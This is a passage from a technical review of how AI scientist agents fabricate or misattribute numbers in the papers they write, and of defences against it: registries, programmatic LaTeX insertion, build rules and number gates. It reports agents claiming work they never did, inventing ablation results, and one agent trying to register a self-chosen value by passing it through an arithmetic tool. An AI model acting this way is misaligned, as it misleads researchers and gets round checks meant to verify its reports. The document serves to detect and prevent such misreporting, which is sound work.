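A rival explanation is that only weaker models make these errors, however the writing stage is designed. *Into the Unknown* offers good evidence for this, because all nine agents had the same tasks, materials and rules. The table combines that study's counts, out of 15 papers per agent, with the traceability failures that Alfaqeeh and colleagues calculated from the official judgments. A harness is the software that runs a model as an agent and gives it tools.

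| Model | Harness | Papers whose numbers contradict the evidence | Papers with false claims of completed work | Traceability checks failed | Papers that passed on integrity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude | 12 | 9 | 53% | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude | 14 | 11 | 58% | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Claude | 13 | 9 | 56% | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude | 5 | 2 | 14% | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 3 | 4 | 8% | 6 |
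| GPT-6 Astra | Codex | 0 | 1 | 0% | 11 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 13 | 9 | 53% | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | Kimi | 14 | 12 | 58% | 0 |
| GLM-5.3 | General-purpose | 11 | 11 | 39% | 0 |

The four Claude models are the cleanest comparison because they share a harness. Three of them each reported numbers that contradicted the evidence in 12 to 14 of 15 papers, while Opus 5.5 did so in 5. No change to the writing stage explains that drop. Newer versions did not always do better, since Opus 5 did slightly worse than Opus 4.8.

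The regression on running time supports the same conclusion. Running time alone explained 11% of the variation in integrity scores, and adding the agent's identity raised this to 61%. However, each agent combines a model and a harness, and both always change from one company to another, so comparisons between companies can't separate their effects.

The judge that gave GPT-6 Astra a perfect record on numbers was also GPT-6 Astra, which may have helped it. But Claude Opus 5.5 as judge also ranked the OpenAI agents first as a group, ahead of the Anthropic agents and those with open-weight models. The evidence that Opus 5.5 improved is also limited, because the judge made only two or three traceability checks per paper, mostly on headline values, and an automatic checker could trace few of Opus 5.5's other numbers to a source.

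The model clearly matters a great deal, but the benchmark never varied the writing stage, so it can't show how much the design matters. The effects of the model and the design are also hard to separate when an agent chooses its own way of working. Many of the agents' papers insert computed values through LaTeX macros, names that stand for stored numbers. If stronger models do this more often, part of their advantage comes from a design they built themselves, but neither study tested this.

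Some evidence suggests that model strength is not the only factor. Among the systems that Chen and colleagues examined, The AI Scientist had mismatches in less than 14% of its claims, while MLR-Agent, a 2025 system, had them in more than half, even though it used newer models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Chen and colleagues suggest that MLR-Agent's simpler structure and lack of code templates may explain the difference. However, MLR-Agent also worked on more open-ended tasks, which may have contributed, and the figures include faults from every stage, not just writing.

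### The comparison that is missing

No published study seems to have changed only what the writing model receives while keeping the model, experiments and template fixed. Jr. AI Scientist comes closest. Its developers improved the writing model's input, but they had no control group.

Such a study would need only one set of finished experiments. The same writing model could draft the paper many times from free-text notes, from a structured summary, and from the raw result files. The researchers could also delete one ablation from the record but leave its row in the table template, so that any number in that row would have to be invented. Separately, they could keep every result but remove the labels that distinguish similar conditions, then count how often the model put values in the wrong row. Allowing "not run" in empty cells would show how much of the invention happens because the template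 requires a number. Repeating these tests with a weaker and a stronger model would show whether better input still helps a model that already makes few errors.

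## Recording results so that a paper can draw on them

A *results registry* is a machine-written table of every value the paper may report, each with its condition, metric and source file. These labels distinguish similar values, and the registry can also record that a result doesn't exist. Later steps can copy values from the registry into the manuscript and reject numbers that have no entry, but both depend on the registry being correct and complete.

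### The fields of an entry

In the invented study, the entry for the new method's standard deviation could look like this:

```
{
  "id": "new_method.test_accuracy.sample_sd",
  "condition": "new_method",
  "metric": "test_accuracy",
  "unit": "fraction of images",
  "metric_direction": "higher is better",
  "statistic": "sample_sd",
  "seeds_planned": 3,
  "seeds_completed": 2,
  "value": 0.00848528137423857,
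  "status": "partial",
  "source_files": ["new_s1.json", "new_s2.json"],
  "code_version": "4f2a91c"
}
```

The most important details to record with a value are its condition, metric and statistic, because the value alone does little to identify the result it came from. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that checking only whether a reported number appears somewhere in an agent's files accepts 87–95% of misattributed numbers.

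Recording the unit prevents the common confusion between percentage points and percent. The new method's gain of 0.008 is 0.8 percentage points, but about 1.0% relative to the baseline's 0.812. Recording the direction shows whether a higher value is better, as with accuracy, or worse, as with a loss. *Scientist World* (2026) uses a scoring format that requires a direction for every metric, a primary metric for every experiment, and a label identifying every method as a baseline or a proposed method. The label would help with cases like the one in which an agent reported the baseline's fidelity as its own method's.

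The entry records both the planned and the actual number of seeds because the two can differ. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) requires agents to take seed counts and file names from the final files, and it halves a write-up's score for claiming three seeds when the run used ten. If the registry holds the count, the writing model doesn't have to search for it.

Values should keep their full precision, since a program can round them later but can't recover lost digits. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) includes a claim from The AI Scientist v2 that three errors were about 0.00253, 0.0362 and 0.00378. An automated audit couldn't verify them because its input lacked the final metrics for two of the runs. A person then found the fuller record, with 0.002534, 0.036155 and 0.003782, and confirmed the claim. The link between the result and a version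 of the source was still incomplete, so an entry needs a code version as well as a file name.

The identifier can be a readable name, as above, or a random code. People can spot a wrong readable name more easily, but a language model can guess one that happens to exist, which is very unlikely with a random code.

### Logged values and computed values

The simplest registry stores only what the experiment code logged. But papers mostly report means, deviations and differences, which the writing model would then have to calculate itself. It is safer to have code compute these and store each result as its own entry, with a list of the entries it was computed from.

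The code must also handle undefined statistics. A single run has no sample standard deviation, but code that divides by n instead of n − 1 returns 0, which looks like perfect repeatability in a table. An entry for a significance test should list the runs on each side and state whether the test paired them. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* describes another audited claim that rested on comparing runs with several seeds against a control that had run only once, a design that could have been mistaken for a paired three-seed experiment.

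Storing every possible comparison is not a good idea either. With k conditions there are k(k − 1)/2 pairwise differences for each metric, so 20 conditions and five metrics give 950. A registry that large also makes chance matches more likely. One alternative is to store the comparisons named in the research plan and compute others on request. For those, the writing model names two entries and an operation, and a program calculates and registers the result.

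### Failed runs and runs that never started

Wong (2026), in *Evaluating Governed LLM-Driven ML Experimentation*, built a record of this kind for single experiments. A language model proposes a change to a training script, and a worker program applies it and runs the training. A separate control program decides what to record and is the only one that writes to the ledger, a file where it can add records but never edits old ones. Each run ends as "kept" if it beats the best score so far, "discarded" if it is valid but no better, or "failed_invalid". A failure also gets a reason, such as a runtime error or a missing metric.

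Crashes are hard to record because a process can't write a record after it has crashed. The control program therefore writes a small marker file before each run and deletes it after recording the outcome. If the process crashes, the marker stays and blocks the next campaign until someone runs a recovery tool that adds a failure record.

Wong compared this ledger with a loop that logged only successful runs. In one campaign of 20 runs, that loop kept 7 records and lost 13, so a model writing from the log could easily conclude that only seven runs had taken place and all had worked. In another, all 30 runs failed and the log was empty, as if nobody had started the campaign. The loop dropped every failure by design, and Wong chose the two tasks for their different failure rates, so the total of 43 lost records out of 50 isn't an estimate of how often systems lose runs.

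A registry that records only attempted runs would miss the ablation in the invented study, because the system never tried to run it. The registry therefore needs an entry for every planned run, marked "not run" until there is an outcome. These entries should come from the research plan, because a list taken from the launch script would repeat the script's omissions, as Claude Fable 5's completion check did. A system that changes its plan as it goes, like The AI Scientist v2, can make the list when it settles on its final experiments and mark the abandoned ones as dropped.

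The record must also distinguish a missing value from zero. If the crashed run in the invented study counted as 0, the new method's mean would fall from 0.820 to 0.547. *Auditable AI-Assisted Research Writing* (2026) applies the same principle to a log of model calls, where failed and aborted calls count as "not obtainable" instead of defaulting to zero.

### AutoResearchClaw's registry

*AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 23-stage AI scientist system that turns a research idea into a finished paper. The system's registry stores the mean and standard deviation of each condition, along with the measurement from every seed.

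The values come from a measuring module that the system places in the sandbox, the isolated container in which the experiment runs. Experiment code reports its results through the module's functions, `report_metric()` and `finalize()`. The module is read-only, so the language model that writes the experiment can't change how the system records a metric. The model could still pass a made-up constant to `report_metric()`, but a separate check for hard-coded metric values runs before the experiment and should catch the obvious cases.

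The system can refine an experiment up to ten times and change direction up to twice. In the pseudocode, it builds the registry after this loop ends and before drafting the paper. The writing model can read the registry but can't modify it.

This order matters because if the registry stays open during writing, the system can add entries to suit the text. If a reviewer asks for another ablation, the system should run it, build a new version of the registry and then revise the paper. The freeze also has to be technically enforced, because a coding agent with a command line may be able to change the permissions on a file it owns. The registry should therefore sit outside the agent's control, or the system should store a hash of it, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the file does.

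Liu and colleagues also ran the system without verification on ten topics, taking the best of three attempts at each. Reviewers accepted five of these papers, compared with three from the full system, but a manual check found that three of the five contained values that had not been measured. The same check found no fabrication in the full system's selected papers. This is good evidence for the registry and its checks as a whole, although the sample is small and the test doesn't show how much each contributed.

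The registry is a whitelist of values that runs produced. As described, it has no entry for an ablation that never ran, so the writing model can't distinguish an experiment that failed from one that nobody planned.

### DREAMS's reference identifiers

DREAMS is a system of language-model agents that simulates materials with density functional theory, a method for calculating the energy of a group of atoms from its electrons. It stores every tool output under a permanent eight-character identifier (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). According to the University of Michigan's page about the project, *Transparency, Provenance, and Trustworthiness*, each record contains the tool's name, its settings and the reasons for them, the value, a description, and the identifiers of the results it came from. Only a tool call can create a record.

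When an agent uses an earlier result to set a parameter on the system's list of sensitive parameters, it must supply both the value and its identifier. A program then checks that the identifier exists and that the stored value equals the supplied one. An invented number fails because the agent has no identifier to give, and a misremembered one fails because it doesn't match the stored value. The same check applies to every numerical claim in a report.

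In one study, agents had to find an energy cutoff, a setting that controls the precision of a simulation. The results were still changing at the highest cutoff they tried, 80 rydbergs, so the selection tool registered nothing. An agent then asked the arithmetic tool to calculate `x0`, with x0 equal to 80, and afterwards `x0 * 1.0`. Either call would have registered a number the agent had chosen as if it were a result. A judge model rejected both, and a longer test later gave a cutoff of 95. A registry therefore needs controls on its calculation tools as well as its files, because a tool that returns its input unchanged lets an agent register any number.

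The two checks can't establish that the agent cited the right result. In the invented study, the writing model could report 0.006 for the new method and cite the baseline's standard deviation. The claim would pass because the identifier exists and the values are equal. DREAMS uses a judge model to assess whether the cited result is a suitable source. A program can do much of this assessment if the registry has separate fields for condition and statistic and each table cell is labeled with what it reports.

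Full verification in DREAMS uses about 13 times as many input tokens as the unguarded system. Much of the increase comes from judge models and longer agent sessions, whereas comparing two stored values takes almost no compute. A registry with only the two basic checks should therefore use far fewer tokens, though Wang and colleagues don't report its usage separately.

### The invented study as registry entries

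All the entries below have the same metric (test accuracy), unit and direction. The short identifiers save space, and the table rounds the new method's standard deviation to eight decimals.

| ID | Condition | Statistic | Seeds completed | Value | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r1 | Baseline | Seed 1 | 1 | 0.812 | Complete | Result file |
| r2 | Baseline | Seed 2 | 1 | 0.806 | Complete | Result file |
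| r3 | Baseline | Seed 3 | 1 | 0.818 | Complete | Result file |
| r4 | New method | Seed 1 | 1 | 0.826 | Complete | Result file |
| r5 | New method | Seed 2 | 1 | 0.814 | Complete | Result file |
| r6 | New method | Seed 3 | 0 | none | Crashed | Error log |
| r7–r9 | Ablation | Seeds 1–3 | 0 | none | Not run | Research plan |
| a1 | Baseline | Mean | 3 of 3 | 0.812 | Complete | r1–r3 |
| a2 | Baseline | Sample standard deviation | 3 of 3 | 0.006 | Complete | r1–r3 |
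| a3 | New method | Mean | 2 of 3 | 0.820 | Partial | r4, r5 |
| a4 | New method | Sample standard deviation | 2 of 3 | 0.00848528 | Partial | r4, r5 |
| a5 | New method minus baseline | Difference of means | 2 and 3 | 0.008 | Partial | a1, a3 |
| a6 | Ablation | Mean | 0 of 3 | none | Not run | r7–r9 |

The manuscript reported "0.820 ± 0.006 over three seeds" for the new method. The mean matches a3. The deviation should match a4, which rounds to 0.008, so 0.006 is wrong wherever it came from. The seed count contradicts a3, in which only two of the three runs finished.

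The ablation's 0.811 conflicts with a6, which also gives the writing model an accurate alternative, "not run", for the table cell.

Some false sentences contain no number. "Removing the component reduces accuracy" depends on the same missing result, but a program can detect the problem only if the sentence has to cite an entry.

### How a registry goes wrong

*Ambiguous keys* are the most likely fault. A key like "accuracy" may mean accuracy on validation or test data, at the last epoch or the best one. If two values share a key, the registry may keep only the later one or leave the writing model to choose. A program should reject duplicate keys rather than silently resolve them.

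Retries cause the same problem even in careful systems. Wong designed the ledger to hold exactly one record per run, but one of its files has two records with the same identifier, the first from the crashed attempt and the second from the restart. Adding an attempt number to the key would separate them. The system also needs a fixed rule for which attempt to report, or the writing model could pick the one with the better score.

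*Overwritten files* break the link between an entry and its evidence. If a later run replaces `results.json`, the path still works but leads to different numbers. Wong found in the released code of AIDE, an agent that searches for better machine learning code, that it saves a snapshot of its whole journal after each step and overwrites the previous one. Giving each run its own file name avoids the problem, and storing a hash makes it possible to detect any replacement that still occurs.

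Computed values can also go out of date. If someone repeats the baseline's second run in the invented study, a1, a2 and a5 all need recalculating. DREAMS treats every result that depended on a replaced one as invalid until the agents produce it again.

Letting the language model compute aggregates can introduce errors into an otherwise sound registry. A model that works from rounded means of 0.82 and 0.81 gets a difference of 0.01, a quarter more than the true 0.008. If it can write that answer into the registry, the wrong number gets an identifier and passes every later check for a match. According to the University of Michigan, early versions of DREAMS had this problem with numbers the agents calculated themselves. The arithmetic tool now checks each input against its stored value before calculating.

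## Inserting numbers and tables by program

A registry gives little protection if the writing model still types the values into the manuscript. With *programmatic insertion*, the model names a registry entry and code puts the value into the text or table, so the model doesn't generate the digits. It still decides which result to cite and what to say about it.

### One sentence from registry to PDF

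In the invented study, a short script reads the registry and writes a file of LaTeX macros, formatting each value on the way:

```
% results.tex, generated from registry version 7
\newcommand{\BaseAccMean}{0.812}
\newcommand{\BaseAccSd}{0.006}
\newcommand{\NewAccMean}{0.820}
\newcommand{\NewAccSd}{0.008}
\newcommand{\NewSeedsDone}{two}
\newcommand{\NewSeedsPlanned}{three}
\newcommand{\GainPoints}{0.8 percentage points}
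\newcommand{\AblationAccMean}{not run}
```

The writing model receives a list of these names with their descriptions and values. It then writes a sentence for the results section (the empty braces preserve the space after each macro):

```
The new method reached a mean accuracy of \NewAccMean{} $\pm$ \NewAccSd{}
over \NewSeedsDone{} of \NewSeedsPlanned{} planned seeds, against
\BaseAccMean{} for the baseline, a gain of \GainPoints.
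```

When LaTeX compiles the paper, it replaces each name with its text:

> The new method reached a mean accuracy of 0.820 ± 0.008 over two of three planned seeds, against 0.812 for the baseline, a gain of 0.8 percentage points.

The standard deviation and the seed count, both wrong in the original manuscript, are now correct. The ablation's macro contains the words "not run", which work in a table cell but produce nonsense in a sentence, such as "accuracy fell to not run". A proofreader will notice that far sooner than an invented 0.811.

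References also make revisions safer. The AI Scientist v2 regenerates the whole LaTeX file in many revision rounds, and a changed digit in 0.820 still leaves a believable number, whereas a changed letter in `\NewAccMean` usually produces an undefined name, which LaTeX reports as an error. The system must treat that error as a failure, because LaTeX can run in a mode that skips undefined names and produces a PDF with a gap where the number should be.

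LaTeX macro names normally contain only letters, so LaTeX reads `\ResNet50Acc` as the macro `\ResNet` followed by the text "50Acc". The script that writes the macros therefore has to spell out digits, and two registry entries could end up with the same name. If they do, `\newcommand` stops with an error, whereas the older `\def` silently replaces the first value with the second.

The model could choose the right macros from their descriptions alone, but it needs the values to write "gain" or "loss" correctly. Because the values are in its input, it can still type one instead of using its macro, unless a later check prevents it.

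### Older tools for human authors

Researchers made copying errors long before language models wrote papers, and programmers built tools to prevent them. Donald Knuth's literate programming, from 1984, keeps a program and its explanation in one source file, from which separate tools produce the runnable code and the readable document. Sweave, which Friedrich Leisch introduced in 2002, applied this idea to statistics. It runs R code that an author writes inside a LaTeX document and puts the output in the text, including single numbers within a sentence. Yihui Xie's knitr later added more document formats and better caching, which saves results so that unchanged code needn't run again.

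With these tools, the calculation is usually next to the sentence that reports its result. An AI scientist system can't easily work this way because its experiments may take hours and finish before the writing starts. Its manuscript has to use stored results.

Systems that generate text from data offer a closer model. *Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023) cites examples going back to 1983. In these early systems, a person wrote template sentences with gaps that matched the fields of a dataset, and a program filled the gaps. The results were accurate but formulaic because the same sentences were used for every record. A language model can instead write a new template for each text.

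### Macros, generated tables and slots

| Form | What the writing model writes | What code supplies | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macro | `\NewAccMean` | The formatted value, when LaTeX compiles the paper | Single numbers in a LaTeX paper |
| Generated table | A line that includes a table file | Every label and value in the table | Results tables |
| Slot filled after generation | `{{ new_method.mean }}` | The value, before the document is compiled | Text in any format, including simple calculations |

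Torroba Hennigen and colleagues tested slots in a system called SymGen. The model receives data in JSON format and writes text with field names in double braces, which a parser replaces with values. The model can write the slots directly, or write ordinary text first and then convert it. The second method takes roughly twice as many tokens, and GPT-3.5 was too unreliable at the conversion for it to be useful.

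They tested how often the model picked the right field by generating summaries of 20 basketball games and judging every reference in context. GPT-3.5 was right 99.8% of the time and GPT-4 99.5%. They also tried adding the references afterwards, by searching the finished text for each value in the data. This was right only 35% and 46% of the time, probably because many players in a game share the same small numbers. A system should therefore have the model insert references as it writes, rather than adding them afterwards.

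At GPT-4's error rate, a paper with 200 inserted numbers would contain about one wrong reference. Current models are much stronger, but a registry may be harder to use than a basketball score sheet, because it can hold twenty ablations that differ in a single setting.

Slots sometimes lowered the quality of the text. On short biographies, texts with slots matched or beat ordinary generation once the prompt contained two examples, but on basketball summaries they were generally somewhat worse. Both results come from automatic scores that compare a text with a human-written one, a crude measure of prose quality. In at most 4% of the outputs in these tests, at least one slot referred to data that did not exist, and the parser printed "undefined".

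For a results table, the writing model doesn't need to choose each value separately. It can request test accuracy for three conditions, and code builds the rows:

| Condition | Test accuracy | Seeds completed |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.812 ± 0.006 | 3 of 3 |
| New method | 0.820 ± 0.008 | 2 of 3 |
| Ablation | not run | 0 of 3 |

Each row takes its label and its values from the same condition in the registry, so the baseline's deviation can't end up next to the new method's mean. Code can also mark the best value in a table, using the record of whether higher or lower is better for that metric. A bug in this code, such as sorting the labels but not the values, could damage every table at once. However, a developer can find such a bug with one small test, whereas a model's copying errors can turn up in any cell of any draft.

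Miyai and colleagues saw fewer copying errors in Jr. AI Scientist after this change but gave no figures. They describe the change only for the ablation tables, and the writing agent receives the baseline and main results only as JSON. The program would also copy any mistake already in a summary.

AutoResearchClaw builds its LaTeX tables from the registry by code, but Liu and colleagues describe placing them in the writing prompt. If the model then copies a table into its draft, it generates every cell again and could change a number. It is safer for the model to write a line such as `\input{main_table.tex}`, which tells LaTeX to insert the file's contents.

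### data-to-paper

*Autonomous LLM-driven research from data to human-verifiable research papers* (Ifargan, Hafner and colleagues, 2024) presents data-to-paper, a system that links every number in a results section to the code that produced it. Given a dataset and a description of it, the system proposes a hypothesis, analyses the data and writes a paper in about an hour. A person can supply the research goal, comment at each step, or only watch.

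The work takes 17 steps, each with a defined output such as a goal, a piece of code or a table. Every step starts a new conversation with a language model, which receives only the earlier outputs the developers consider relevant. This makes the model less likely to mix in unrelated material, and makes it possible to tell which numbers it was given. A program checks each output against fixed rules and returns any errors to the model. In some steps, a language model then reviews the output in a separate conversation.

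Three steps carry the numbers towards the paper:

1. The model writes Python code for the analysis. The system runs it and keeps the output files.
2. The model writes more code, which turns these outputs into tables for the paper.
3. The model writes the results section, with the tables and other numerical outputs in its prompt.

In the first two steps, values pass between files without the model retyping them. In the third, the model types numbers into sentences, and the system traces them. Before the model starts writing, the system gives every number in the prompt a unique label. The model must wrap each number it writes in a link to the matching label. For the new method's mean in the invented study, it would write something like `\hyperlink{a3}{0.820}`. A program then checks that every number has a link and that the link's target matches the label in the prompt.

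This differs from insertion, because the model still generates the digits. It combines a typed number with a reference that a program can check. For values that the analysis didn't produce directly, data-to-paper comes closer to true insertion. The model writes a formula and an explanation inside a command called `\num`, as in this version of the invented study:

```
\num(\hyperlink{a3}{0.820} - \hyperlink{a1}{0.812},
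     "difference between the mean accuracies")
```

The system calculates the result and prints it in the sentence. It adds the formula and the explanation to an appendix called "Notes". A reader of the PDF can click the number to reach its note, then continue to the table, the output file and the lines of code that wrote the file.

Ifargan and colleagues checked the papers by hand. They first let the system choose its own goals for two public datasets, a health survey with 253,680 responses and a record of Twitter interactions between members of the US Congress. Eight of the ten papers had a correct analysis and only minor flaws. In one of the other two, the system misinterpreted a correct analysis, and in the second it made unfounded claims based on a wrong one. The tables matched the analysis in all ten papers.

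They also gave the system the goals of two published medical studies and ran it ten times on each. For a study of newborn care, all ten analyses were correct, but two papers misinterpreted the results. The other study compared several machine learning models and formulas for placing a breathing tube in children. With the original goal, 90% of the papers contained errors, but when the goal asked for fewer models, the error rate fell to 10–20%. Even with the original goal, two or three one-sentence comments from a person during each run were enough to produce accurate papers.

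These error rates are little evidence of whether the links prevent errors, because the system wrote all of the counted papers before the links were added. Ifargan and colleagues released some linked manuscripts but did not compare errors with and without links. The rates are also mainly of historical interest, since the system used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The types of error are more useful. The tables made by code were correct, and the serious mistakes were in the analysis or in the text about it.

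### Derived values, rounding and units

A formula like the one in data-to-paper records a calculation that might otherwise go unrecorded. Alfaqeeh and colleagues checked by hand 14 numbers from Claude Opus 5.5's papers that their automatic checker had failed to trace. Some were traceable, but the agent had computed others while writing and had not saved them anywhere.

The code that evaluates a formula also needs rules for rounding and units. The invented study's difference of 0.008 can be reported as a gain of 0.8 percentage points, a gain of 1.0% relative to the baseline, or a 4.3% fall in the error rate (0.008 / 0.188 = 0.0426). All three are correct, but a writer who prefers the most impressive figure can choose the last, so a registry might hold only the version that the field normally uses.

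Unit mistakes happen when the macro supplies the value and the model supplies the unit. If the macro contains only "0.8" and the model adds a percent sign, the paper reports a gain of 0.8%. A reader who takes that as a relative gain would expect an accuracy of about 0.8185 instead of 0.820. If the macro contains the raw 0.008 and the model adds a percent sign, the reported gain is 100 times too small. The example above avoids both mistakes because `\GainPoints` includes the words "percentage points".

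Rounding too early causes a different error. In the earlier example, subtracting the rounded means 0.82 and 0.81 gives 0.01, or 1.0 percentage points, instead of 0.008. The correct relative gain is also 1.0%, so a proofreader who recalculates it might accept the wrong difference. The code should calculate with full precision and round once, at the end.

Correctly rounded numbers can still look inconsistent. If the table shows 0.82 and 0.81 while the text reports a gain of 0.8 percentage points, readers who subtract will get 1.0. Printing three decimals in the table makes the values agree. Different programs can also round the same number differently. Python formats 0.8125 to three decimals as 0.812, because it rounds exact ties to the nearest even digit, while most spreadsheets show 0.813. Using one formatting function for all text, tables and figure labels prevents these mismatches.

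Some systems store several forms of each number in advance. The registry in *One Reflection Is Not Enough* (2026) contains rounded and percentage versions of each measured value, along with arithmetic combinations that a separate list permits. The stored forms help a program recognize numbers that a model has typed. If the program inserts the numbers itself, storing each value once and formatting it on request is simpler.

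### What to print when there is no value

The system needs a defined value to insert when the text refers to an experiment that never ran, or it will produce one by accident. data-to-paper instructs the model to write "[unknown]" for a missing number and abandons the whole run if it finds this placeholder. This is safe, but a system whose experiments take days would lose too much work. With a "not run" entry in the registry, the system can keep the rest of the paper.

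*Paper Pilot* (2026), a report on a writing system that involves a human author, describes a test of placeholders on three small, invented datasets. Some of the tests were traps designed to elicit a fabricated result. Under the system's strict rules, GPT-4o mini still made up values in 27% of the traps and wrote "[TBD]" in the rest, while GPT-5.2 wrote "[TBD]" every time. The share of fabricated numbers across all reported values also fell, from 21% to 5% for one model and from 13% to 4% for the other. With so few datasets, the percentages are rough, but they suggest that models will leave a gap when the rules allow it, though the weaker model did so less reliably.

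Default values are more dangerous than placeholders. Lee and colleagues excerpt an agent log in which a macro file contains both "real" and "fallback" macros. A fallback can let a paper compile while experiments are still running. But if the fallback is a plausible number and the real value never replaces it, the finished paper reports a result that no run produced. A fallback should contain text that nobody could mistake for a result.

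### Build rules against outdated values

*Sibyl-AutoResearch* (2026), which draws on records from an automated research system, lists outdated tables and mismatches between paper and evidence as recurring problems. Inserted numbers can also go out of date, because a macro file is a copy of the registry at one moment. If the crashed run in the invented study later succeeds, the registry changes, but `results.tex` stays the same until something regenerates it.

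A build rule states which files each output depends on and how to produce it again. Make, a program that software developers have used since the 1970s, compares the times at which files last changed and reruns a command if any input is newer than its output:

```
results.tex: registry.json make_macros.py
	python make_macros.py registry.json results.tex

main_table.tex: registry.json make_table.py
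	python make_table.py registry.json main_table.tex

paper.pdf: paper.tex results.tex main_table.tex
	latexmk -pdf paper.tex
```

A change to the registry now regenerates the macros, the table and the PDF. Another rule should make the registry depend on the raw result files. The rules only help if every part of the system uses them, so the writing model shouldn't be able to compile the paper by calling LaTeX directly.

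Suppose the third run of the new method finally completes with an accuracy of 0.790. The mean falls from 0.820 to 0.810, the standard deviation rises from 0.008 to 0.018, and the new method is now slightly worse than the baseline. After the rebuild, the results sentence reads:

> The new method reached a mean accuracy of 0.810 ± 0.018 over three of three planned seeds, against 0.812 for the baseline, a gain of -0.2 percentage points.

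When results change after the text is written, the program updates the numbers but leaves the wording around them out of date. An outdated claim such as "our method improves accuracy" is harder to notice because it contains no number that could look odd beside the wording. The build therefore needs to list every sentence whose references have changed and return it to the writing model. It should also return any claim that depends on those results without quoting them, which it can identify only if the model attached a reference to the claim.

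Build rules can fail to detect outdated or incomplete files. File times are unreliable after someone copies or restores a folder, so comparing hashes is safer. A script that crashes halfway can leave an incomplete `results.tex` that is newer than the registry, so Make may treat it as finished. Writing to a temporary file and renaming it at the end avoids this. By default, knitr's caching detects changes in the code but not in a data file that the code reads.

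A successful build doesn't guarantee a sound document either. Liu and colleagues audited 20 papers from AutoResearchClaw and found the same figure inserted twice in 16 of them and an image caption turned into a section heading in 17. Of the ten papers they tried to compile in a single pass, three failed, although some might have compiled with a tool that runs LaTeX several times.

If a build fails because of an unknown LaTeX macro and the system asks the writing model to fix the error, the quickest fix is to replace the macro with a typed number. The repair prompt should allow the model to correct the reference or request a new entry, and the model should not have permission to edit the generated files.

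### Wrong references and false sentences

Insertion guarantees that the printed value matches the entry the model named, but the model can name the wrong entry, just as it can cite the wrong identifier in DREAMS. If it writes `\BaseAccSd` in the sentence about the new method, the paper again reports ± 0.006. This mistake is easier to find, because the LaTeX source shows that the value belongs to the baseline.

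Some wrong references print the right number at first. In the invented study, the baseline's mean and its score with seed 1 are both 0.812. If the model refers to the seed 1 score instead of the mean, the PDF looks correct. But if someone repeats the run with seed 2 and gets 0.800 instead of 0.806, the mean drops to 0.810 while the paper still shows 0.812. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues counted such references as errors even when the text was right.

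A sentence can also be wrong when its number is correct. For example, "The new method significantly outperforms the baseline, by 0.8 percentage points" gives the correct difference, but the study never tested whether that difference was significant. The data-to-paper manuscript that misread a correct analysis had the same kind of fault.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues expect that inserting values from result files would remove most of the misattribution they observed. This is plausible for some of their cases. For example, a registry that contains only results can't supply a timer reading or a training setting. But an agent that chose the wrong name could still report the baseline's fidelity of 0.9992 as the new method's result.

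The agents often used macros but still misattributed many numbers. The study didn't separate inserted numbers from typed ones, and the agents may have typed most of the misattributed values, so this result doesn't show that insertion fails. A macro also gives no protection if the agent typed its value by hand. The LaTeX sources and result files are public, so other researchers could check which macros came from a script and compare their error rate with that of typed numbers.

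## Blocking numbers the model types itself

A writing model that has a macro for every result can still type a value directly, and the compiled PDF looks the same either way. There are four ways to enforce macro use, from least to most strict: an instruction in the prompt, a program that scans the draft, a restriction on the tokens the model can generate, and fixed sentence forms that code selects based on the statistics.

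### An instruction in the prompt

An instruction such as "use a macro for every result" is easy to add, but Jr. AI Scientist kept inventing experiments despite an explicit ban. A later comparison of methods also found that a written instruction had little effect on numbers.

In *Provenance Before Prose*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) had Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro write reports from finished statistical results, using seven methods. The models wrote 20 reports per method on brain connectivity and obesity, and 800 per method on clinical trials. A program flagged numbers that had no match in the evidence. Instructing the models to stay faithful to the evidence left the average flag score at 0.55 on the brain reports and lowered it only from 0.27 to 0.25 on the trial reports.

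The instruction did make the wording more careful, cutting strong statements without a hedge from 2.95 to 1.95 per brain report. An instruction is worth including, and it may work better if it names a macro to use instead of typing a number than if it only asks for accuracy. The system still needs a check that works even when the model ignores the instruction.

### A scan of the draft

A *number gate* is a program that rejects or blanks any number in the draft that has no matching registry entry. The strictest kind reads the LaTeX source before compilation, when every result should still be a macro. It treats any typed digit outside a short list of exceptions as an error, whatever its value. A more lenient gate lets the model type numbers, then extracts them and checks whether the same values are in the registry.

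In the hypothetical study, a ban on typed digits would block all three values in the faulty table. A gate that compares values would accept the correct 0.820 and block the fabricated 0.811, but it would catch the misplaced 0.006 only if it searched the new method's entries alone. Neither check would catch the false "over three seeds" unless it also covered numbers written as words.

A gate that compares values needs a strict definition of a match. When Fan and colleagues measured how much reports varied between runs, they treated two numbers as equal if they differed by at most 0.001 or 5%. In a gate, that tolerance would accept anything from 0.779 to 0.861 as the new method's mean, including the invented 0.811. A better rule rounds the registry value v to the d decimals that the draft prints and requires equality with the printed number p:

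p = round(v, d).

The stored 0.00848528 then matches 0.008 but not 0.006. The rule also needs a minimum precision for each metric, because every accuracy in the study rounds to 0.8. Even then, a wrong number can match an entry by chance.

The extraction step must recognize 0.82, .82, 82\% and 8.2 × 10⁻¹ as the same value. If it misses a format, numbers in that format pass unchecked. A developer can test this by planting false values in a draft, one in each format, and confirming that the gate catches them all.

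The gate should only be able to accept, reject or blank a number, not rewrite the text, so that it can't add new numbers. Fan and colleagues tested a method in which a language model checks the finished draft and rewrites it. On the brain reports, this method had the worst flag score of all those tested, 0.90, and the least stable content, which they attribute to material that the rewrite added. On the trial reports, it scored 0.24, slightly better than no check.

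### Restricted decoding

Restricted decoding prevents the model from generating certain tokens at all. Before each token, the software removes the forbidden ones and rescales the probabilities of the rest. If A is the set of allowed tokens, the new probability of a token t in A is

P′(t | context) = P(t | context) / Σ P(u | context), with the sum over all u in A.

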